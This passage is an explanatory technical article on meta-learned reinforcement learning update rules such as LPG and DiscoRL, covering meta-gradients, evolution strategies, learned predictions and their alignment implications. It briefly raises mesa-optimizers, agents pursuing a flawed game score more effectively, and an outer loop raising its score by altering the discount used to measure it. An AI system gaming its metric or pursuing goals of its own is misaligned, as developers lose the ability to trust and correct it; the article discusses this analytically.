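# Alignment implications of meta-learned reinforcement learning update rules

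## Update rules in reinforcement learning and how they are learned

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its own parameters to collect more reward later. The update rule is the procedure that turns the agent's experience into those changes. For decades researchers wrote update rules by hand, guided by theory and extensive experiment. Since about 2018 some have searched for rules automatically, using a computer to train many agents and repeatedly adjust the rule so that the trained agents score higher. A prominent result is DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind system from 2025 whose learned rule outperforms many hand-designed ones.

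AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. An update rule determines how the reward a developer specifies shapes an agent's behaviour. A learned rule is selected because it produces high scores, and nobody chooses its contents. This leaves open what else agents learn from such a rule, whether the rule or its agents come to search for ways to achieve goals of their own, and how anyone would find out. Researchers call a learned algorithm that searches in this way a mesa-optimizer.

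### Agents, returns and the policy gradient

An agent interacts with an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot. At time $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state. The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The parameters $\theta$ are usually the weights of a neural network.

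A good agent collects reward over the long run, so the quantity to maximize is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its weight, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it keeps about nine tenths. The expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ is $J(\theta)$.

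Two more quantities help to judge single actions. The value function $V(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ onward under its current policy. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in that state, minus $V(s)$. If a state has a value of 5 and one action has an expected return of 7, that action's advantage is +2.

Nobody hands the agent its value function, so it has to estimate one from the same experience it is learning from. Waiting for the full return is slow and noisy. Most algorithms therefore bootstrap: they add up the rewards of the next $n$ steps and plug in the current value estimate for everything after that. The estimated advantage is then

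$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t).$$

Bootstrapping reduces noise at the price of building one estimate on top of another, which may be wrong.

With these pieces the basic policy gradient update is short:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ sets the sign and size of each time step's contribution to the update, so actions that did better than average become more likely and the others less likely. Dividing the sum by $N$ averages these contributions over a batch of $N$ time steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

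Much of an update rule is open to choice. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents often do better when they train with a discount below 1, especially early in learning, even on problems that clearly require giving weight to distant rewards. The return used in an update rule therefore need not equal the return the developer cares about.

Taking several gradient steps on each batch would reduce the amount of experience the plain update needs, but *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that this often changes the policy destructively. The paper proposes proximal policy optimization (PPO), which became a standard hand-designed rule and is still the reference point for training language models in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026). PPO uses the policy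 ratio $\rho$, which is the probability of the chosen action under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the old policy that collected the batch. The ratio equals 1 before the update and grows as the action becomes more probable. PPO maximizes the average of $\min\left(\rho \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)$, where clipping holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy took an action 10% of the time. If the action turned out well, raising its probability improves the objective only up to 12%. If it turned out badly, lowering its probability helps only down to 8%. When an update has moved a probability the wrong way, taking the minimum keeps the full penalty. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman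 and colleagues measured an average of −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Values of 0.1 and 0.3 both did worse than 0.2.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

The number 0.2 rests on trial and comparison, and so do many other parts of hand-designed rules. Learning the rule means handing that trial and comparison to an optimizer. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, any update rule has the form

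$$\theta' = \theta + f(\tau, \theta, \eta),$$

where $\tau$ is a stretch of experience and $\eta$ stands for the meta-parameters, the numbers that define the rule. In their own experiments $\eta$ was very small, consisting of the discount and a setting that controls bootstrapping. It can also be large. Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the rule that Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, introduced, is a neural network with roughly 200,000 weights. A rule stored as network weights is a black-box rule, and one stored as a formula or a readable program is a symbolic rule.

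The inner loop is ordinary training. It takes the current $\eta$, starts an agent from random parameters $\theta_0$, and applies $f$ again and again until the agent has parameters $\theta_K$ after $K$ updates. That whole run is one lifetime. The outer loop compares lifetimes and changes $\eta$. Its target is the meta-objective:

$$\eta^* = \arg\max_\eta \ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\!\left[ J_{\mathcal{E}}(\theta_K) \right]$$

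Here $J_{\mathcal{E}}(\theta_K)$ is the expected return in environment $\mathcal{E}$ of the agent that the rule produced. Averaging over environments penalizes rules that work on only one game, and averaging over initializations penalizes rules that work only from favorable initial parameters. The meta-parameters affect $J$ only through $\theta_K$, which depends on every update in the agent's lifetime.

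Once the outer loop has finished, its users freeze $\eta$ and train new agents with it, possibly in environments unlike the discovery environments. Discovery can therefore be worthwhile even if it takes a great deal of compute, because the resulting rule can train any number of later agents.

### A meta-gradient worked by hand

The meta-gradient is the derivative of the meta-objective with respect to $\eta$. A toy case with one parameter, one environment, one starting point and a single update shows how it works. The expected return is $J(\theta) = -(\theta - 1)^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 1$. The agent starts at $\theta = 0$, and the only meta-parameter is the step size, $\eta = 0.1$.

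The slope of $J$ at 0 is $-2(0-1) = 2$. The inner step gives $\theta' = 0 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, and $J$ rises from −1 to −0.64.

Now the outer loop needs the effect of $\eta$ on that result, and the chain rule splits it in two:

$$\frac{dJ(\theta')}{d\eta} = \frac{dJ}{d\theta'} \times \frac{d\theta'}{d\eta} = 1.6 \times 2 = 3.2$$

The 1.6 is the slope of $J$ at 0.2, and the 2 is the derivative of $\theta' = 0 + 2\eta$ with respect to $\eta$. Since the product is positive, a larger step size would have given a higher $J$. An outer step of size 0.05 raises $\eta$ to $0.1 + 0.05 \times 3.2 = 0.26$. The same inner step from $\theta = 0$ then gives $\theta' = 0.52$ and $J = -0.23$, compared with −0.64 at the old step size. The agent took one inner step in both cases, so the improvement came from a better update rule rather than extra training.

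A second inner step shows where the trouble begins. With $\eta$ back at 0.1, the agent moves from $\theta_1 = 0.2$ to $\theta_2 = \theta_1 + 2\eta(1 - \theta_1) = 0.36$. The step size now acts on $\theta_2$ both directly and through $\theta_1$:

$$\frac{d\theta_2}{d\eta} = 2(1-\theta_1) + (1 - 2\eta)\frac{d\theta_1}{d\eta} = 1.6 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.2$$

The factor 0.8 is $1 + \eta J''$, where the second derivative $J''$ is −2. For a neural network, the second derivative is a huge matrix, and each further update introduces another.

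Xu and colleagues largely avoid this in practice by replacing the full derivative with a running trace in which older updates fade, and they note that counting only the latest update may often be enough. They also evaluate the updated agent on fresh experience with a fixed reference discount, even though the rule's own discount keeps changing. Without a fixed reference, the outer loop could raise the score by changing the discount used to compute it.

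### Three ways to search, and what they cost

Automatic differentiation software can compute exact meta-gradients without writing those matrices out, but it must keep the intermediate results of each inner update in memory. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) report that computation and the memory a naive implementation uses both grow in proportion to the number of inner updates. They cut memory use more than tenfold and running time by up to 25% by reordering the differentiation, but they still consider it an open question whether the approach suits networks with billions of parameters.

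The usual workaround is to differentiate through a window of updates far shorter than a lifetime. This changes the search's objective to favor rules that make agents do well soon. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They gave LPG two more inputs, the fraction of the lifetime already over and its total length, so that it could in principle explore more early on and less later. Meta-gradients failed to find a rule that used this information, but evolution strategies, which score whole lifetimes, found one.

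Discovering an update rule takes a lot of compute, even with short windows. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), discovering Disco103, the rule that DeepMind released with DiscoRL, used 2,048 Google TPUv3 cores for 60 hours. Gaspard followed the same procedure with only about 616 GPU-hours, using agents with lifetimes of at most 1 million steps, compared with up to 200 million in DiscoRL. The resulting rule beat its own untrained starting point on all 26 games tested, sixteen of which were used to discover it, but lost to DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015, on most of the 26.

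Evolution strategies need no derivative of the training process. They add random noise $\epsilon$ to the meta-parameters, train agents with each noisy version of the rule, and move $\eta$ toward the noise that scored well:

$$\nabla_\eta \, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\!\left[F(\eta + \sigma\epsilon)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\!\left[F(\eta + \sigma\epsilon)\, \epsilon\right]$$

$F$ is the meta-objective and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. This method gives the same answer for the toy example. A training run with a step size of 0.11 ends at $J = -0.6084$, and one with a step size of 0.09 ends at $J = -0.6724$. Dividing the difference in $J$ by the difference in step size, 0.02, gives 3.2.

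With evolution strategies, memory use does not grow with the length of an agent's lifetime, so the search can optimize the return at the very end of training. But it requires many training runs. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), from OpenAI, UC Berkeley and MIT, describes 256 parallel workers that each trained a complete agent in every one of 5,000 rounds. Learning one rule therefore took 1.28 million agents, though each was trained only briefly. Longer runs require even more computation. *Celo2* (2026), a paper on learned optimizers, recommends a variant called persistent evolution strategies, which does not have to wait for every run to finish.

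The third option is to search over programs. A program has no weights to adjust, so the search edits code or formulas, trains agents with each candidate and keeps the better ones. Most edits are useless, but in one experiment from *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), the best formula scored 3.907, compared with 2.28 for the standard loss it built on. That loss, the squared gap between a prediction and its bootstrapped target, ranked 13,246th among the candidates. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) left direct program search out of its experiments because of the compute required. It cites Lion, an optimizer for neural networks in general, whose discoverers had to evaluate 30,000 functions for a single run of the search. Each evaluation takes even more compute in reinforcement learning, because the agents also need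 a simulated environment.

Language models have made program search more practical because their edits usually run and often make sense. Goldie and colleagues say such searches use tens of candidates. Larger searches are still slow. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) trained each candidate 25 times, using five random seeds in each of five environments. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 graphics processors, and a search ran for ten generations. The environments were small, ranging from balancing a pole to making a simulated two-legged cheetah run.

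The computing requirements of these searches are hard to compare because the hardware, agents and tasks all differ. For alignment, the kind of rule each search produces matters more. A language model proposes rules as code with an explanation attached, and Goldie and colleagues rate them highly interpretable. But the model needed a good existing algorithm to start from, and it failed to use a rule's inputs when there were about twenty. Black-box rules handled many inputs and long lifetimes, but Goldie and colleagues rate them almost completely uninterpretable.

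### From 1987 to 2020

The idea of learning an update rule is much older than the computing power it needs. Schmidhuber (1987), in *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it, but conceded that the computers of the day were too weak for the self-reference this required. In a retrospective, *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) describes the work that followed, including neural networks that run and alter their own learning algorithm (from 1992) and reinforcement learners that modify the way they modify themselves (from 1994). Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* presented one of these neural networks, mainly to show that it was possible in principle. Other early researchers learned update rules for neural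 networks or adapted their learning rates. Deep learning later brought the idea to harder tasks. In 2018, Xu and colleagues adjusted the discount and the bootstrapping while an agent was learning and set a new record across 57 Atari games. The same year, *Evolved Policy Gradients* replaced the agent's whole loss function with a learned one. According to Oh and colleagues, rules from this period transferred at best to unseen tasks within the same physics simulator, and they either stayed within one domain or relied on a human-designed value function. LPG, in 2020, did not rely on such a value function. Its outer loop had to discover both what the agent should predict and how to learn from the prediction, and a rule discovered in toy environments could also train agents on Atari games.

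## Learned rules that choose what the agent predicts

With a hand-designed rule, a person decides what the agent predicts. For example, a value function estimates future return because researchers defined it that way and wrote an update that trains it to do so. Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), from 2020, and its successor DiscoRL leave this decision to the outer loop. Both give the agent extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and the search for a high-scoring rule determines what those outputs come to represent. This matters for alignment because the meta-objective then determines part of what the agent learns about its future, and researchers have no definition to check those predictions against.

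### Inside Learned Policy Gradient

For every state, an LPG agent's network produces a policy and a prediction vector, $y_\theta(s)$, which consists of 30 numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The update rule is a separate network. It processes 20 time steps of experience at once, and its input for each step is

$$x_t = [\,r_t,\ d_t,\ \gamma,\ \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),\ y_\theta(s_t),\ y_\theta(s_{t+1})\,],$$

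where $d_t$ marks whether the episode has ended. The last two entries are the prediction vectors of the current state and the next one. The observation is missing from the list, and so is the identity of the action; the rule receives only the probability that the policy assigned to it. Because of these omissions, Oh and colleagues could use one set of weights to train agents in environments with entirely different observations and controls.

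A small network compresses each prediction vector to a single number, which leaves six numbers per time step. These go into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory as it goes. It runs backward, from the last time step to the first, because whether an action was good depends on what came later. The return is also easiest to compute from the end, since $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. The memory resets wherever an episode ends. In early experiments, this made it harder for the rule to exploit patterns specific to one environment, and the rule generalized better.

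For each time step the LSTM produces a number $\hat{\pi}$ and a target vector $\hat{y}$. The agent then changes its parameters in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat{\pi} \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat{y}\big)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient with $\hat{\pi}$ in place of the advantage, so a positive $\hat{\pi}$ makes the action more probable. The second term pulls the agent's prediction toward the target with strength $\alpha_y$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. For example, if the vectors had two entries instead of 30, and the agent predicted (0.5, 0.5) when the target was (0.8, 0.2), the divergence would be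 0.22. An update that moved the prediction to (0.6, 0.4) would reduce it to 0.10, regardless of what the entries represent.

### A prediction with no assigned meaning

One possible setting of LPG's weights would roughly reproduce a textbook algorithm, with the vector $y$ encoding expected return, $\hat{y}$ the bootstrapped return, and $\hat{\pi}$ the advantage. But the outer loop selects weights only by the scores they produce. It starts from random weights, so at first $y$ follows arbitrary targets. The search has to find what $y$ should predict and how $\hat{\pi}$ should use it together, because $y$ has no useful effect on behaviour until $\hat{\pi}$ depends on it sensibly, and $\hat{\pi}$ cannot do that until $y$ carries some information.

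The rule works on 20 time steps, while most training episodes last between 20 and 2,000. A reward 500 steps away can therefore influence the current update only if the prediction vector at the end of the 20 steps already contains some information about it. This created a strong incentive to find predictions that contain such information.

To find out what the vector represented, Oh and colleagues froze a policy in a grid world and let the rule update only $y$. Some entries became large near rewarding states, and the large values then spread to neighbouring states, much as they do in a value function. They then trained a small network to recover the true values from $y$. At a discount of 0.995, the one in use, the network was almost as accurate with $y$ as with values from a standard hand-designed method. At lower discounts, down to 0.9, it was more accurate with $y$, because the standard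 method's single number held too little information about shorter horizons. The vector held information about several horizons, although nobody had specified that it should.

Textbook value learning provably converges to the expected return when the agent stores a separate value for every state. LPG has no such guarantee, and its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge. They did neither when Oh and colleagues tested the rule on 128 grid worlds. Starting from two different random predictions for the same policy, the rule drove both to almost the same vector on average. This is reassuring evidence about small grid worlds, but a different rule from the same search might behave differently.

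### How the outer loop found LPG

LPG's meta-objective is the expected return at the end of an agent's lifetime, but the meta-gradient passes through only five updates at a time. Each update used 64 parallel copies of the environment for 20 steps, or 1,280 steps in all. Lifetimes lasted from 1 million to 30 million steps, so an agent went through roughly 800 to 23,000 updates. Five updates covered less than 1% of even the shortest lifetime.

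Maximizing return alone turned out to be unstable. Oh and colleagues added four regularizers, which are extra terms that discourage extreme solutions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\eta \log \pi_{\theta'}(a \mid s)\,G + \beta_0 \nabla_\eta \mathcal{H}(\pi_{\theta'}) + \beta_1 \nabla_\eta \mathcal{H}(y_{\theta'}) - \beta_2 \nabla_\eta \|\hat{\pi}\|^2 - \beta_3 \nabla_\eta \|\hat{y}\|^2\right]$$

Here $\theta'$ is the agent's parameters after the window of updates, and $G$ is the return. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is highest when a distribution spreads its probability evenly and zero when it puts all of it on one option. The first two regularizers therefore favor rules that leave agents with less deterministic policies and predictions. The last two penalize large outputs from the rule, which keeps single updates from changing the agent too much. The weight $\beta_0$ was 0.01 or 0.02, and the others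 were 0.001.

Hand-designed algorithms often add an entropy bonus to the agent's update. LPG instead uses entropy terms to train the update rule, and the agent's own update contains none of them. The outer loop therefore selected for more than return, because its designers had built in a mild preference for agents that keep some randomness.

Another source of instability was the agents' step size. If a step size suits one environment but is too large for another, the two push the scale of $\hat{\pi}$ in opposite directions. Oh and colleagues used a simple selection procedure to choose the agent's learning rate and $\alpha_y$ for each lifetime, favoring values that had led to high final returns in the same environment. Removing this procedure, the entropy term for $y$, or the penalties on large outputs made discovery much less stable. The procedure needs many lifetimes of experience, so it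 only works during discovery. Anyone who uses the finished rule in a new environment has to pick these settings by hand, as with an ordinary algorithm.

The outer loop used a hand-designed algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy gradient method that learns a value function to reduce noise. LPG had no access to that value function. The search used 960 parallel lifetimes and about 10 billion steps of experience, and took around 24 hours on 16 cores of Google's TPUv2 chips.

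### From toy environments to Atari

Oh and colleagues meta-trained LPG in 15 small environments. In five grid worlds, objects worth +1 or −1 stay in the same places throughout a lifetime. In another five, the objects move between episodes, so an agent cannot memorize their positions. The remaining five environments are chains in which the first action alone determines whether the episode ends in +1 or −1, up to 50 steps later. Some chains add random rewards along the way, and in one the two relevant bits of the observation are mixed in with 20 random ones.

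LPG did better than A2C, the algorithm used to find it, on most of these 15 environments, though the search had optimized LPG for exactly these tasks. A comparison with LPG-V is more informative. Oh and colleagues used the same search to find this rule, which learned only the policy update and used an ordinary value function. Its training was stable even without the regularizers, but it ended up much worse than LPG and not clearly better than A2C. Most of LPG's advantage therefore came from learning what to predict.

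They then used LPG to train new agents on 57 Atari games, and these agents outscored humans on 14. They had chosen the best version of the rule and its settings by its scores on Breakout and Boxing, so those two games were not entirely new to it. For Atari, they also added a hand-designed baseline that learns to predict $\hat{\pi}$ and that the agent subtracts from it, which improved scores slightly. LPG still trailed A2C overall. It beat A2C on a few games, such as Tutankham, but learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a poor policy in Yars' Revenge.

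DiscoRL has since beaten all of these scores, but the findings about transfer still hold. Transfer improved as the set of discovery environments grew, and some kinds of environment helped far more than others. Adding the delayed chains, which look nothing like a video game, significantly improved performance on Atari. Oh and colleagues took this to mean that a small, well-chosen set of environments might be enough to discover a general rule, though DiscoRL, five years later, relied on a large and difficult set.

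### DiscoRL's meta-network

Five of LPG's seven authors also worked on DiscoRL, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Like LPG, DiscoRL uses a neural network, called the meta-network, to supply the targets toward which an agent moves its policy and predictions (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, project page). The two differ in how much the agent predicts, how much information the rule receives, and how long the rule retains information.

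The released code makes these differences concrete. *disco-torch*, an independent version of that code for the PyTorch library, lists five outputs that an agent must have:

| Output | Size | Who sets its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy $\pi$ | one probability per action | fixed by hand |
| State prediction $y$ | 600 numbers | the learned rule |
| Action prediction $z$ | 600 numbers for each action | the learned rule |
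| Action value $q$ | 601 numbers for each action | fixed by hand |
| Next policy | one probability per action, for each current action | fixed by hand |

In an Atari game with 18 actions, that comes to 11,400 numbers per state, none with an assigned meaning, compared with 30 in LPG. The action predictions, which LPG lacked, let the rule train the agent to predict what would follow from each action it could take.

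LPG's policy output was one number per time step, a push up or down on the action taken. DiscoRL's meta-network instead produces a complete target distribution over actions. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the agent minimizes

$$L(\theta) = D(\hat{\pi}, \pi_\theta) + D(\hat{y}, y_\theta) + D(\hat{z}, z_\theta) + L_{\text{fixed}}(\theta),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and hats mark the meta-network's targets. The last term covers the two predictions with fixed meanings, the action value and the next policy.

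With that fixed term, DiscoRL restores part of what LPG had removed. LPG had no value function, whereas DiscoRL's agents learn one by a hand-designed method. According to Asystemoffields's *disco-103*, the description that accompanies a converted copy of the weights, the meta-network's inputs include advantages. The outer loop therefore no longer had to discover how to estimate returns before it could make any progress, and could search for predictions that add something to those estimates.

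Humans made several choices in designing the value function. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) gives the formula, which compresses a return $x$ to $\text{sgn}(x)(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1) + 0.001x$ and then expresses the result as a weighted mixture of the two nearest whole numbers between −300 and 300. A return of 99 becomes 9.099, which the agent represents as about 90% weight on 9 and 10% on 10. Compression lets one output cover both games scored in single points and games scored in thousands.

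DiscoRL's meta-network has two parts that work on different timescales. One is an LSTM with 256 units that runs backward over each stretch of experience, as in LPG. The other is an LSTM with 128 units that receives averages over the whole batch and keeps its memory across updates for the agent's entire lifetime. Its output multiplies the internal state of the first part, so it can strengthen or suppress particular signals as training goes on. The published form of LPG has no such memory. In DiscoRL, the same experience can lead to different targets early and late in a lifetime, even though $\eta$ stays frozen. Predicting what the rule will do therefore requires both its weights and its current memory.

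### A population of agents sharing one rule

The meta-network starts with random weights, so the rule at first updates agents at random. Hundreds of agents train in parallel, each in its own environment, using the same meta-network. The outer loop estimates how well the updated agents perform and calculates how changing the meta-network would have improved their performance. As in the previous section's worked example, the derivative runs from the return to the agent's parameters, then to the targets, and then to $\eta$.

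Gaspard followed the same procedure on a small budget and describes it in more detail. Each agent trains for a randomly chosen lifetime, and a new agent with random parameters then replaces it. DiscoRL's lifetimes were 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps. Because agents start at different times, the population always contains both beginners and experienced agents, and the rule has to work for all of them. In Gaspard's replication, 43 million of the 225 million steps were separate test runs to evaluate the updated agents. Gaspard also limited the size of each agent's meta-gradient before averaging, so that no one environment could dominate the change to the rule.

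DiscoRL used more total experience than LPG, but the increase was smaller than its hardware suggests. According to Gaspard, the version discovered on Atari reached its best rule after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion across 57 games, which is around three and a half times the experience LPG used. A step in an Atari game involves a far larger agent than a step in LPG's toy environments, where in most cases the agent was a table with one row per state. The extra computation went mainly into harder environments and bigger agents.

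### Mixed-mode differentiation

Training large agents this way would run out of memory with the standard method of computing meta-gradients. Kemaev and colleagues, all of whom also worked on DiscoRL, developed a solution that relies on the two ways software can differentiate a program.

Reverse mode runs the program, stores every intermediate result, and then works backward from the output. One backward pass gives the derivative of a single output with respect to every input, so it is the standard choice for neural networks. Forward mode carries a small change in the inputs through the program alongside the normal calculation. One pass gives the effect of only one direction of change, but the software does not have to store intermediate results for later.

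A meta-gradient depends on $H$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, but calculating it only requires the product of $H$ and a vector $v$. Existing software computed this product by applying reverse-mode differentiation twice, so it stored intermediate results for the first gradient calculation and then more for differentiating through that calculation.

Kemaev and colleagues used the fact that $H$ is symmetric. Multiplying it by $v$ from the left gives the same numbers as multiplying from the right, and the product from the right has a simple meaning. It is the rate at which the gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction $v$:

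$$Hv = \left.\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\, \nabla L(\theta + \epsilon v)\right|_{\epsilon = 0}$$

The loss $L = \theta_1^2\,\theta_2$ has gradient $(6, 1)$ at $\theta = (1, 3)$. Increasing $\theta_1$ by 0.01 changes the gradient to $(6.06, 1.0201)$, and dividing the change by 0.01 gives $(6, 2.01)$. The exact rate of change in the direction $v = (1, 0)$ is $(6, 2)$, the first column of the Hessian $H$. The estimate uses two gradients and doesn't require computing $H$. Forward mode computes the exact rate without a finite step, so the software can use reverse mode for the gradient and forward mode for its change, which is why the method is called mixed-mode differentiation. Programmers have to rewrite the update so that the gradient is a separate input, which takes a few lines of code.

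Mixed-mode differentiation works together with checkpointing, an older method that saves memory by doing more computation. Checkpointing stores the agent's parameters and optimizer state after each update, then recalculates the other intermediate results one update at a time. If $A$ is the memory for one update's intermediate results and $P$ is the memory for parameters and optimizer state, checkpointing reduces the total for $T$ updates from about $T(A + P)$ to $A + TP$. Mixed-mode differentiation then reduces $A$, which is usually much larger than $P$. In networks built from a stack of similar blocks, $A$ stops growing with the number of blocks, so deeper networks save more memory.

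Kemaev and colleagues tested this on language models in 135 configurations for each of three tasks: learning the step sizes, the starting weights or the weights of training examples. The main tests used two to eight inner updates. In 80% of the configurations, working memory fell by about 75%, and the median time saving was 12%. With models of up to 16 billion parameters, working memory fell about tenfold on graphics processors and more than twentyfold on TPUs. These figures exclude the $TP$ part, which the method does not reduce. The results show that the calculation is feasible for large networks, but they do not show whether the search would find a good reinforcement learning rule at that size.

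For DiscoRL, Oh and colleagues combined mixed-mode differentiation with repeated checkpointing, lower numerical precision, and moving parameters out of the chips' memory ahead of time. They also made the whole process deterministic and able to resume from a saved state, mainly to survive hardware failures. This also makes a discovery run exactly repeatable, so an auditor with enough computing power could in principle replay it and find out when the rule acquired some property.

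### Disco57 and Disco103

The name DiscoRL refers to both the method and the rules it discovers. The team discovered two rules, each named for the number of environments used to discover it. For Disco57, the team used the 57 Atari games. For Disco103, it added ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
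|---|---|---|
| Atari (57 games) | used for discovery | used for discovery |
| ProcGen (16 games) | held out | used for discovery |
| DMLab-30 (30 tasks) | held out | used for discovery |
| Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban | held out | held out |

Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon adventure and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes. A held-out benchmark is one that was not used to learn the rule. Each agent still trains on it, starting from random parameters and playing for millions of steps while the frozen rule updates those parameters. The benchmark therefore tests whether the rule can train an agent on a new game.

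Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or came close to the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks. Luo credits Disco103 with state-of-the-art results on Atari and ProcGen, but both sets of games were used to discover Disco103, so its scores there show what selection can achieve on known tasks. Disco57's results on ProcGen and DMLab-30, and both rules' results on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, are better evidence of generality. Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL performed well in environments outside the discovery set, including ones with radically different observations and actions. It also worked for agents with many more parameters, and much more training data, than those used in discovery.

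Performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the discovery environments, and with the total amount of experience. LPG had shown the same trend with toy tasks. The step from Disco57 to Disco103 added both more environments and new kinds of environments, so comparing the two rules cannot separate the effects of these changes. LPG's delayed chains suggest that variety matters in its own right.

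An independent test had more mixed results. Gaspard trained agents with Disco103 on six tasks and compared them with agents trained by DQN. Disco103 did better on Q*bert, with an average score of 874 against 409, and slightly better on Seaquest, though that difference was small compared with the variation between runs. DQN did better on the other four, including Breakout, where it scored 9.2 against 1.6. The four Atari games among the six tasks were all in Disco103's discovery set. But Gaspard's agents had small networks, received the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen, and trained for 4 million steps, far fewer than in DiscoRL's own evaluation. The result therefore does not contradict the published scores, but it does mean that a user cannot count on the rule's advantage after changing the agent and the training budget.

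Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025), the official code repository, contains the weights of Disco103 and programs to train agents with it and discover new rules. It includes only one environment, Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object. The open licence allows anyone to use and modify the code, but the company does not plan to maintain it actively. Disco103 is small, with 754,778 weights by Asystemoffields' count. In the test run published with *disco-torch*, an agent trained by Disco103 caught 12% of the objects after 50 updates, 36% after 300, and 100% after 400.

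Outsiders can run the rule on a single graphics processor and inspect every weight, but few could afford to repeat the search that produced it. Luo also points out that the original team analyzed what the predictions mean for Disco57. That analysis found signals about upcoming large rewards and the agent's own future uncertainty. The publicly available weights, however, are for Disco103. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, already train Disco103 agents alongside other learning agents, although the rule was discovered in a single-agent setting.

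### What people still write by hand

In both LPG and DiscoRL, the reward comes from the environment, and the learned rule doesn't change it. If a game's score is a poor measure of what its designers wanted, a better rule will make agents pursue that score more effectively.

People also designed the agent's network and the rule's network. They chose how many predictions an agent makes, what information the rule receives, and that the rule processes experience backward through time. These choices limit which rules the search can find. For example, LPG never receives the identity of an action, so it cannot treat two actions differently on that basis. In DiscoRL, people also specified the value function, the replay buffer of past experience, and a slowly changing copy of the agent's network that stabilizes its targets.

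The outer optimizer is also hand-designed. LPG's outer loop used A2C, which has a conventional value function, to find an update rule that doesn't use one. Gaspard's replication of DiscoRL trained the meta-network with Adam, a standard neural network optimizer. Neither system improves the procedure that improves its update rule.

The choice of environments probably matters most. In 2020, Oh and colleagues predicted that research could shift from developing algorithms by hand to building the right set of environments. They also warned that a rule might pick up unintended biases from that set, but thought this unlikely for LPG because rewards are almost the only environment-specific information it receives. This argument is reasonable for LPG, which takes in six numbers per time step and resets its memory at the end of each episode. It is weaker for DiscoRL, whose rule has richer inputs, thousands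 of predictions to shape, and a memory that lasts for the agent's whole lifetime.

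## Learned losses, learned optimizers and rules written as programs

LPG and DiscoRL replace most of an update rule at once, while other systems learn one part and keep the rest. In an ordinary deep reinforcement learning rule, a loss function turns experience into a number that training should reduce, and an optimizer such as Adam uses the gradient of that number to update the agent's parameters. A search can replace either the loss function or the optimizer with a neural network, or have a language model rewrite the code. The choice affects how far the learned rule can depart from the reward the developer specified.

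### A loss that does not need the reward

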